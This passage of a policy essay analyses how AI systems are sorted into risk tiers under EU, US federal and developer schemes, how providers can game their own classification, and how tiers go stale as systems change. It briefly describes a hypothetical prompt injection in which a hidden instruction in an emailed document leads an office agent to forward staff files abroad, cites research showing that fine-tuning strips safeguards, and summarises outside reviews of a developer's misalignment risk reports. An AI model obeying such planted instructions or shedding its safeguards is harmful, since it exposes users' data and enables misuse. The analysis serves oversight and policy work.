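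Compute thresholds miss both small models that are dangerous and small models that are harmful only because of their role. Heim and Koessler want compute used only as a first filter and leave specialised models to other rules, but for the biological design model those rules mostly don't exist.

The best reply, shared by all four sides, is that nobody meant these schemes to work alone. A federal agency rates its systems for security and then checks their uses separately. The EU has a list of uses, rules for powerful models and the GDPR. Judging each scheme on its own would therefore be unfair. The table largely supports this defence, since at least one scheme responds to the main danger for the fraud scorer, the CV ranker, the coding agent and the internal frontier model.

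The defence fails for the biological model and the companion chatbot. All four schemes could apply perfectly and still leave the biological model unexamined, while the chatbot would get safeguards that have little to do with what the states allege. More overlap between the schemes would not help, because none of them has the right trigger.

The defence also assumes that the schemes apply in the same place, but often they don't. A private employer in a US state without a law on AI in hiring could use the CV ranker on local applicants without meeting any of the four triggers. The federal ratings bind only federal agencies, the EU's rules don't cover a purely local American use, and the model is too small and too weak to meet the remaining triggers. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but the employer doesn't have to check the ranker before using it.

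## Who does the classifying, and the incentive to classify low

An employer who decides that a hiring law doesn't cover its software saves the cost of complying, and often nobody checks the decision. Each of the four schemes has this problem to some degree, because whoever makes the first classification would usually also bear the cost of a high one.

Federal officials rate their own agency's systems, and a moderate rating requires more security controls than a low one. In the EU, the provider decides whether its product has a listed use and whether it qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption. Developers test their own models against thresholds they mostly wrote themselves and report their own training compute.

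Some incentives discourage classifying low. A cloud company with a higher FedRAMP class can sell to more agencies, and an EU provider that misclassifies a product to avoid the rules risks a fine. If the fine were €1 million, even a 1% chance of getting caught would mean an expected fine of €10,000, more than the €8,000 the Commission estimates for documenting a high-risk system. But documentation is only part of the cost of high-risk status, and the chance of getting caught may be well below 1% if nobody checks.

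### Risk hacking

A company can get a low rating without lying if it is allowed to choose how to calculate the risk. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". They argue that if the law leaves the method to providers and deployers, each can pick the interpretation of probability, severity or "combination" that suits it.

Suppose a regulator lets providers work out their own tier, and a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The provider estimates that each year the chatbot will cause one user in 1,000 to take a wrong dose and end up in hospital, and rates the severity of this harm at 80 out of 100. The numbers and cut-offs in this example are invented, since the AI Act has no such scale.

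One defensible method is to multiply probability by severity and call a system high-risk if the result is above 0.5:

Expected harm = 0.001 × 80 = 0.08

The chatbot is well below the cut-off, so it goes in the low tier.

Another defensible method starts with severity. Any system that could cause harm rated 70 or more is high-risk, unless the probability of that harm is below one in 10,000. The chatbot's potential harm is rated 80 and has a probability of one in 1,000, so the chatbot is high-risk.

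Neither method is always stricter. A second chatbot that gives one customer in five the wrong opening hours, a harm with a severity of 3, would have an expected harm of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which makes it high-risk under the first method and low-risk under the second. The second method gives the more sensible answer for both chatbots, but a provider of the medicines chatbot could cite standard economics textbooks to defend the first.

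The provider can also choose how to deal with missing evidence. Suppose its only evidence is a pilot in which none of 300 users came to harm. If it takes the observed frequency as the probability, the expected harm is zero. If it instead uses the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, the probability is about 1%, the expected harm is about 0.8, and the chatbot is high-risk even under the first method.

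These two choices create opposite incentives. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a provider that relies on observed frequency has a reason to collect little data, because harm it never observes counts as zero. With the upper bound, a small pilot counts against the provider, which would need 478 users without an injury to get below the cut-off of 0.5. A regulator could therefore encourage providers to test more just by specifying which estimate they must use. Gasiola and colleagues suggest asking for estimates under several interpretations, which would at least show when the tier depends on the method.

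How far this applies to the EU's high-risk list is debatable. Gasiola and colleagues treat the Article 6(3) exemption as a risk assessment that the provider carries out. The Commission's draft guidelines base the exemption on what the system does, which leaves no separate calculation to manipulate. If the Commission is right, a provider who wants a low rating will adjust its product description instead, for example by calling a recommendation "preparation". Risk calculations would still matter later, when the provider of a high-risk system has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

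### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence of what happens when companies decide whether a rule covers them comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law on automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

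The city's rules interpret "substantially assist" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as an interview, and people outside the company can't observe how recruiters weigh the score.

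For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. Only 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (about 3%) had posted the required notice. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. Some probably used no such tool, and some may have decided that theirs didn't count. The study dates from the law's first year, so it can't show how employers behave now.

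The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 helps separate these explanations. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about such tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

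The vague definition was only part of the problem. The auditors could identify likely violations from outside, but the department wasn't looking hard enough to find them. Applicants were also in a poor position to complain, because those who get no notice usually don't know that software was involved.

### Systems whose tier is unclear

A company that gives itself a low rating may simply be unsure how to classify its system. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft AI Act. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and 40% were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

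The study tested an early draft. Legislators have since added the Article 6(3) exemption. The Commission has also published worked examples, which should settle some of the unclear cases, but the exemption creates new ones, such as a summary of a job application that may amount to an evaluation. Companies that resolve every unclear case in their own favour could cut the number of systems classified as high-risk by more than half without making an obviously wrong claim.

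A survey that appliedAI and several partner organisations published in December 2022 suggests that some companies don't instinctively choose the lower tier. Of the more than 100 European AI start-ups surveyed, a third thought their systems would be high-risk, while the Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. But answering "high-risk" in a survey places no obligations on a start-up and may help it argue that the law is too broad. Article 6 doesn't apply to the systems on the list until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers classify them when the classification has legal effect.

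### Determinations and waivers in US agencies

US agencies have two ways to avoid the duties for high-impact uses under M-25-21. They can rebut the presumption that a listed use is high-impact, or accept the label and waive one or more required practices. The agency's chief AI officer may grant a waiver in writing if a practice would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

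In both cases, the agency that wants to use the system makes the decision. Its chief AI officer must track waivers and report them to the White House budget office, which creates some outside pressure. The form for the 2025 inventories also has a separate answer for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact but determined were not, which makes it possible to count these cases.

An agency that determines a use isn't high-impact doesn't need a waiver for it, so a low number of waivers would not show that agencies were following the rules strictly. The count also depends on the quality of the inventories. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. Those inventories predate the current memorandum, but agencies still compile their own.

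### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, review several of its judgements about its own models. These reviews show in unusual detail how a developer reaches a low rating.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer distinguish between them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

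METR (2026) considered this weak evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but other evidence led it to agree that the risk was very low. That evidence included its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

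The August report covered a different risk, that a model might act against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting. Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that "low" was probably right. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

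If METR is right, the low rating won't last, because the models are becoming more capable. But METR's review was relatively brief and used only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change while the company was checking the review.

In November METR examined Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic's public August report had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR thought readers would have learned more if Anthropic had described the speed-up as roughly 2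 instead of less than 2.

The public wording was misleading, though arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised METR's central estimate as about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That uncertainty was much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so nobody could know which side of the threshold the company was on, and Anthropic told the public only the more reassuring part of what it believed.

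Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days after Cotra's post, it said it had met it. METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risk from automated research was low. The case shows that a company can be right about that risk and still be too generous to itself about a threshold, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic slanted the report on purpose.

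### Whether outside reviewers are independent enough

METR's reviews were useful because it could see evidence that the public couldn't, but readers have to take much of what METR reports on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and even a regulator might have agreed to some of the redactions, since faster competitors would add to the danger. The evaluators could say what kind of evidence was missing, but nobody outside can check what they inferred from it.

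Outside assessors' access to AI companies has improved over the year. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). In October, according to a Japanese news report, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish (春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026)).

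*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

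METR's published criticism is some evidence against the first charge, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call its host's evidence inadequate, as METR did in May and again in October. The charge about authority is harder to answer. METR can embarrass a developer but can't change the developer's classification, and a company that disliked the reviews could stop inviting them.

### Registering the systems that providers exempt

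Public registration is a check that takes fewer resources. Providers must register exempted systems in an EU database, so competitors, journalists and applicants can see which products providers have exempted despite a listed use.

The European Union's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act would have deleted this duty in order to reduce the burden on companies. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. Providers would still have had to document their reasons, but an authority could have asked for them only after finding out that the product existed.

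Legislators kept the duty to register, which the European Union describes in the final text as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they shortened the form by deleting the list of member states where the system is on sale and the short summary of why the provider thinks the system isn't high-risk.

An entry for the CV reformatter will therefore show its purpose and the condition its provider relies on, such as a narrow procedural task, but not the provider's reasoning. Only authorities can request the full assessment, and the deleted summary was the part of the entry that would have let outsiders spot a weak argument. Entries for uses in law enforcement, migration and border control are in a section of the database that the public can't see.

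Registration also misses providers who conclude that their product has no listed use, just as New York's publication requirement misses employers who consider themselves outside the law. A regulator would have to search the market for such products, as the state comptroller's auditors did.

### Outside assessment, testing and designation

An outside assessor can help only if it is involved before the classification is final. In the EU, independent bodies check some high-risk systems before sale, but a provider that has classified its product as exempt never sends it to them. Even on the list of sensitive uses, biometrics is the only area for which the amended Act gives these bodies a code, and the provider of a CV ranker, for example, checks its own compliance.

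Levy and Perl propose a different division of labour in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which the system must work. A statistical test would then calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate, without access to the model's internals. This would stop the provider from choosing a convenient method or cut-off, the choice that makes risk hacking possible.

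The demonstration uses an automatic braking system, where "failure" has a fairly clear meaning. The test measures how often small random changes to the input lead to a wrong answer, and it deliberately excludes malicious attacks. It wouldn't reveal that a CV ranker consistently undervalues foreign degrees, or that a criminal can use a coding agent. The principle that the authority should set the standard is more widely useful than the test.

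Regulators can also investigate for themselves. The amended Act puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems where the same company built both the general-purpose model and the product. The Office may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, demand access to a system and appoint independent experts. It can recover its costs from a company that broke the rules, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs it. If a national authority suspects a violation by a company the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

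These powers are much stronger than METR's, because a company can't withdraw its consent. But a regulator has to choose where to use them. The unit for general-purpose models had 36 staff in the summer, and a team of that size can't examine every assistant whose provider has excluded recruitment from its terms.

Designation, which the Commission can already use for general-purpose models, takes the decision away from the company. It is the strongest remedy for a biased classification, but the authority needs to know enough about the model to justify its decision, and the developer holds most of that information. Official confirmation on request, as in South Korea, helps companies that are unsure of their classification but does little about those that prefer not to find out.

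### Which trigger is hardest to shade

Compute is arguably the hardest trigger for a developer to tilt in its own favour without lying outright, because it measures work done by physical chips. An authority can compare the parameter-based and hardware-based estimates, and check both against cloud records if the developer rented its chips. Grok 4's developer would have to understate the model's compute about fiftyfold to get below the EU threshold, which would be hard to reconcile with the company's purchases of chips and electricity.

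A developer whose model is near the EU threshold of 10^25 operations can more easily classify it low. The two methods of estimation differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a model could be above the threshold by one method, at 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and below it by the other, at about 9.3 × 10^24. Regulators can close this gap by prescribing the method. They can do little about a developer that honestly reports a low figure because it distilled its model from a larger one.

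Data types are about as hard to misreport. An inspector can open a database and see whether it contains Social Security numbers. NIST's catalogue provides a starting rating for each common type of information, so an official who chooses a lower one has to justify it. The agency also has a selfish reason to be careful, because it will have to deal with the consequences if its records leak. A provider of hiring software has less to lose from a wrong rating, since the rejected applicants bear most of the harm.

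Officials still have discretion in judging how much damage a leak would do, and they can overlook what several harmless types of data reveal when combined. But they can't easily deny that the data exists.

How easily a company can understate what its system is used for depends on how the rule defines use. A specialised provider that tells the authorities its product only reformats CVs has to advertise it the same way, and customers who want a ranking will buy something else. Understating is much easier under rules that depend on how much weight a person gives to a score, like New York's and M-25-21, because the only evidence may be what the recruiter or official says.

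Classifying by capability gives a developer the most discretion, because the developer words the threshold, chooses the tests and decides how much effort to put into them. Outsiders can correct some of this if they get access. Once an independent tester has watched a model break into a network, the developer can dispute the test conditions but not that the break-in happened. A model's failure on a test is much easier to produce than a success and much harder to interpret, so a regulator should be most suspicious when a developer justifies a low tier by citing its own tests that the model failed.

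## Whether a classification stays right when the system changes

An accurate classification can still go out of date, because companies keep changing AI systems after classifying them. An impact level reflects the files a system could access on the day officials rated it. A declared purpose, a test score and a compute figure also describe the system at one point in time.

Suppose a software vendor sells an office assistant that searches a customer's files, summarises documents and drafts emails. Its customers include a US federal agency and a European employer. Another company, the developer, trained the underlying 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND rule, so the model is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The developer tested the model and found no dangerous abilities. The agency rates the assistant moderate-impact because the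 files contain personal details about staff. The vendor's materials clearly rule out every use on the EU's high-risk list.

Over the next year the assistant changes in five ways:

| Change | Federal impact level | EU high-risk rules | Capability thresholds | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Probably the same after a review | No change | Crossed, if the developer retests | Rises, but stays below 10^25 |
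| The vendor fine-tunes it | Changes only if new types of information come in | No change | Unclear, because the vendor may not test | Rises by about 1/90,000 |
| It uses more computation per answer | No change | No change | Depends on the computation allowed in tests | No change |
| It gains tools and permissions | Probably the same after a review | No change | Depends on the tools allowed in tests | No change |
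| A customer uses it for hiring | Probably the same | Becomes high-risk | No change | No change |

### A new version of the model

The developer trains the model on another 3 trillion tokens, mostly computer code, and the vendor switches to the new version. Total training compute rises to 7.56 × 10^24 operations, which is still below the EU threshold. Suppose the new version can also break into poorly defended networks, which the old one couldn't.

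Federal rules require the agency to look at such an update. A senior official must authorise a system before the agency uses it. Agencies used to repeat this at least every three years, but they can now monitor a system continuously and reauthorise it when something important happens. NIST's guide says a significant change, meaning one likely to have a substantive effect on security or privacy, may require a new authorisation. Its examples include an upgraded application and new types of information. For a moderate-impact system, staff must also consider the security effects of a change before they approve it.

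However, these reviews focus on whether the agency's own systems and files are still safe. As with the benefits chatbot, the information hasn't changed, so the impact level probably won't either, and nothing requires officials to look for the new hacking ability.

The assistant stays outside the EU's high-risk rules because its purpose hasn't changed. The European Commission wouldn't consider the update a new model either. It treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, because it has found no good boundary between minor and major changes and wants to give companies legal certainty. As a result, a much stronger version released today under a new name may still have until August 2027 to comply, as older models do. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a version qualifies, because that can depend on unpublished details of its training.

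Developers can run their own tests to check whether a classification still holds. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how the company deploys a model, such as a major new feature, makes the earlier evidence inapplicable. It also covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, but a developer has to run some tests to discover such a gain. Anthropic used to retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, but it now relies more on periodic risk reports. A fixed trigger makes it harder for a developer to justify skipping tests when a launch is approaching, though a dangerous ability could still appear just before the trigger is reached.

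### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

The vendor now fine-tunes the model on 200 million tokens of business correspondence, so that its emails sound less like a machine's. This takes:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^6) = 8.4 × 10^19

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider under EU law, with a provider's duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* simplifies the rule, saying this happens only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's more detailed answers call this threshold an indicative criterion. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

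The vendor is far below the threshold of one-third of the model's training compute, which is 2.5 × 10^24 operations. It would have to train on more than 6 trillion tokens to cross it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet this criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Even a modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

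If the developer keeps its training compute secret and the vendor can't estimate it, the fallback threshold is one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for other general-purpose models. The latter is about 75 times lower than the threshold the vendor would face if it knew the true figure. The vendor's small modification is still far below it, but a more ambitious modifier could take on a provider's duties just because the developer kept its compute secret.

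Compute is also a poor measure of how much fine-tuning can change a model. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken safeguards somewhat. The vendor may therefore have unintentionally made its assistant more willing to help criminals. The developer's earlier tests wouldn't show this, and the vendor may never have planned to run its own.

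The Commission's rule still has a sensible purpose. Thousands of companies fine-tune models, and most of them only want a better tone or more specialist vocabulary. Treating each one as a model provider would be expensive and create needless paperwork. A better rule might exempt ordinary fine-tuning but require a short safety test afterwards to check that the model still refuses harmful requests, which costs much less than meeting a provider's full duties.

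### More computation for each answer

The vendor then adds a setting called "think harder". The assistant used to write a 500-token answer straight away. With the new setting it makes 50 separate attempts at a problem, writes about 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each, and selects the best result.

At two operations per parameter per token, the two settings compare as follows:

Quick answer: 2 × (70 × 10^9) × 500 = 7 × 10^13

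"Think harder": 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (50 × 20,000) = 1.4 × 10^17

The second answer takes 2,000 times as much computation, although the weights are identical and the training compute hasn't risen at all.

Longer reasoning helps because a language model does a limited amount of work for each token. When it writes out intermediate steps, it can use each one in the next, and it has a chance to notice a mistake and go back. Multiple attempts help in a different way. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

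1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. The extra attempts help only if someone can pick out the successful one. A hacker can do this by checking whether a stolen password opens the account. Someone who wants a laboratory procedure may have to test each suggestion physically, which is slow and dangerous. More attempts should therefore add more to a model's cyber risk than to its biological risk.

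A model's attempts at a task aren't really independent, since it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave a model real software faults to repair. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every fault had been equally hard and the attempts independent, 250 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them. Even so, the share of faults fixed more than tripled without any change to the model's training.

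*Beyond Training*, the September 2026 paper on governing AI at the point of use, draws on earlier work that identifies four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold. Developers can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model they already have, or spend more computation when the model runs. Only the last needs no extra training. The paper suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, and the paper doesn't measure the effect.

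The paper accepts training thresholds as a first screen but concludes that they can't govern what customers later do with a model. Large AI companies already count the tokens in each request, including reasoning tokens, to bill for them. A regulator could ask for those records to supplement the thresholds.

A threshold based on inference compute would be hard to set. Training compute is a single figure for each model, while inference compute varies between customers and between questions. A law would have to specify whether it counts compute per answer, per user or per month. *Beyond Training* also warns that any cut-off would become outdated as models become more efficient, and that companies' records exclude models people run on their own machines.

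The developer could take account of inference more directly by running its tests with as much computation as customers or attackers are likely to use. The EU's code of practice suggests additional inference compute and new tools as possible triggers for light tests between full evaluations. But the code applies only to models with systemic risk, and the assistant's model is below the threshold at which such risk is presumed. Unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk, the code doesn't require anyone to test its "think harder" setting.

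### Tools and permissions

Next, the vendor turns the assistant into an AI agent. The assistant could already read a user's email, calendar and files, and now it can also send messages, change records, run programs and log in to other services.

Suppose an outsider emails the agency a document with a hidden instruction to forward all staff files to an address abroad. The old assistant might have written a strange summary, which an employee would have deleted, but the new one might send the files. Mistakes that don't involve an attack can also do more damage, because no one has to approve the new assistant's actions before they take effect.

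The new permissions don't meet any of the usual conditions for reclassification, because the assistant still handles the same types of information, has the same declared purpose and uses the same model. The federal impact level is particularly insensitive to them because officials set it by assuming that a security failure has already happened and rating the harm. The permissions make a failure more likely, but a leak of the staff files would be as harmful as before.

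The federal scheme instead handles permissions through its controls, mainly the least-privilege limits required for moderate-impact systems. These limits are a good defence if staff know which agents they have. ATARC's *Adopting an AI-Enhanced Risk-Based Approach for Cybersecurity Efficiency*, a summary of a discussion about federal cybersecurity, reports that users and developers are starting to create agents that nobody tracks centrally. Participants suggested treating agents like junior employees, with supervision, limited authority and trust that grows over time. The summary gives no figures, so it is evidence of the participants' concerns but not of how many untracked agents exist.

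According to the European Commission, agents are not a separate category under the AI Act, because the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. The Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities apply to them, as do the high-risk rules if an agent has a listed use. A model's autonomy and access to tools can also determine whether the Commission designates it as a systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage" and has sought outside help to test their safety.

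The Commission is right that agents don't escape the Act, but that doesn't settle which tier they belong in. The office assistant is in the same tier whether or not it can send email, because the high-risk list is based on purposes. Designation could take tools into account, but it applies to the model, while the vendor or customer often decides what the assistant can reach.

An agent can also move into a listed use without anyone choosing it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper by Daniel Schnurr, points out that the Act's rules on changes of purpose assume that a company makes the change deliberately. If a manager asks the assistant to fill a vacancy, it may find the applications, rank them and invite three people to interview, although neither the vendor nor the manager set out to deploy a recruitment system. Schnurr thinks the Commission needs to say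 who would be responsible.

### AI features in products that agencies already use

An agency may acquire an AI system through an ordinary software update. Suppose it approved a word processor years ago, and an update adds an assistant that can search every document the user can open. The documents are the same ones the agency considered when it rated the product.

Participants in the ATARC discussion said that agencies often can't see how such features work and may not be able to turn them off without losing functions they need. They also said that FedRAMP was not designed to evaluate how an AI system behaves or where its training data came from. A cloud product could therefore keep a valid certificate while its new assistant gives staff confident but false answers.

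FedRAMP has recognised part of the problem. Its newer rules on significant changes call for advance notice of some changes, including new AI features that affect federal data differently from existing services, so agencies can review these features before their staff use them. But the requirement again depends on what happens to the data. If an existing assistant gets a much stronger model and handles the same documents in the same way, the provider could reasonably treat the change as routine.

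### When a customer turns the assistant to hiring

Finally, the European employer connects the assistant to its recruitment inbox and uses it to rank applicants. The model's abilities and training compute are unchanged, and applicants' details would probably get the same moderate rating as staff records. Only the use-based classification changes, and the new one is right because the assistant can now keep people from getting jobs.

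According to datalawgy's summary of Article 25 of the AI Act, another company can take on a provider's duties by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The employer has done the last of these, so it becomes the provider of a recruitment system.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* specifies the help that an original vendor must normally provide: adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The vendor in this example is exempt because it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. But a separate paragraph on companies that supply parts of a high-risk system has no such exception, so the vendor might still have to provide some help. CERRE considers it unclear how the two paragraphs relate.

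A system's use may change too gradually for anyone to notice. CERRE describes a company whose recruiters still rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs. Some of them then ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically. At some point the assistant is evaluating people, though the company never decided to change its purpose. A strict reading would make many ordinary employers into providers, but a lenient one would miss what may be the easiest way for AI to enter hiring.

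The vendor may not find out about the change either. The Act doesn't appear to require the employer to tell the vendor, and a company that sells access to thousands of customers can't follow what each one does. Under the American memorandum on high-impact AI, an agency that started ranking applicants would have to make a new determination itself, but there too someone has to realise that the use has changed.

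### When an updated system counts as a new one

Once the hiring assistant is high-risk, later changes come under the Act's rule on substantial modification. The original conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. The system is then legally new and needs another assessment. This rule could not have applied to the first four changes to the office assistant, because it covers only systems that are already high-risk.

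CERRE gives several examples of changes that are hard to decide. An employer might extend a ranker from entry-level shop jobs to every vacancy, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a better one. Each change could affect some groups of applicants more than others, even if the code or the purpose stays the same.

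The words "foresee or plan" give providers a good deal of control. If a provider describes a wide range of future updates in its first assessment, fewer of them will count as substantial later. This is useful when the provider has tested that range, as it might for a system that keeps learning from new data, but less so when the plan is so broad that nearly any update fits.

Small updates can also add up. If a provider considers a one-point fall in accuracy too small to matter, ten such updates could take a system from 90% to 80% without any of them counting as a substantial modification. CERRE therefore suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks of the combined effect, but would otherwise keep routine updates outside the rule so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. Large technology companies would benefit from that approach, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft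 supported the series the paper belongs to. The argument still has merit, since a provider that has to repeat an assessment after each update may put off fixing faults. EU guidance on product rules reduces this work by allowing a company to reuse tests of anything the change didn't affect.

A change in one system can also make another one less safe. In CERRE's hospital example, one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first program's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. But the scores it sends to the second program now have a different meaning, so the second program's alarms may become less reliable even though the program itself, its classification and its paperwork have not changed.

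Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes a more explicit test of whether a system is still the same. The system must have the same function and the same commitments about how it should work, such as fairness and clear explanations, and must meet them to the same degree. In Ferrario's main example, a company retrains a hospital's triage software every night for a month and adds new fairness rules. The company insists the system is the same because its accuracy is stable, but doctors find that its explanations have become useless. Under Ferrario's test, it is a different system unless the company planned for the changes. The test rightly covers more than accuracy, but applied strictly it would also make a system new whenever it improved, so a regulator would still have to decide how much change to tolerate.

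### How slowly the lists and thresholds change

The rules can go out of date as well as the classifications. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider factors such as how many people the use could harm, how dependent they are on the result and whether the harm is reversible. It can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk, if this doesn't lower overall protection.

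The Commission makes these changes through delegated acts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission reviews the list every year, but its first report on whether the areas themselves need changing isn't due until August 2028. Further reports are due every four years after that.

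The Commission does not appear to have added any uses through this process so far, and the July 2026 amendment left Article 7 as it was. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the draft guidelines explaining the existing list appeared in May, after an initial deadline in February. The compute threshold is still the one that negotiators chose in December 2023. Legislators can move faster when they agree on a problem, as they did with systems that make intimate images. The ban on those systems took effect within about a year of the original proposal for the amendment.

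American data ratings change even more slowly. NIST's catalogue of information types dates from 2008, and its replacement has been in draft since 2024. A leaked medical record still does much the same harm as it did in 2008, so the delay matters less than it might seem. Model capabilities change much faster. In April 2026 the best model completed the AI Security Institute's weakly defended test network in only some of its runs, and by December a newer model had completed the institute's hardest network in every run.

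Companies can revise their thresholds at that pace, as Anthropic showed when it reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May. But Anthropic also has to comply with the threshold it revised. A delegated act takes longer partly because other institutions have time to object.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

Companies can answer that a rule is useful only if it stays the same long enough for them to follow it. A developer books chips and plans a training run months in advance. A recruitment company may spend a year preparing documentation, and Europe's standards bodies have needed more than three years to produce one of the standards for high-risk AI. If the list or threshold changed every few months, large companies could hire more lawyers, but small ones might give up on the product. Stability also helps outsiders, who can compare this year's classifications with last year's only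 if the rule hasn't changed.

This is a strong argument against frequent, unpredictable changes to the rules, but a much weaker one against retesting systems. A law could require a new test every six months, after a major model update, or before an assistant gains the power to act without approval. Companies would know these requirements years in advance and could plan for them as easily as for a one-time test.

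Europe's recent experience also shows that slow procedures don't guarantee certainty. The amendment postponing the high-risk duties came into force only six days before the duties for listed uses were due to start. By then, companies that had prepared on time had already paid for much of the work, while those that had counted on a delay got another 16 months.

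## Combining the triggers, and regulating the developer instead

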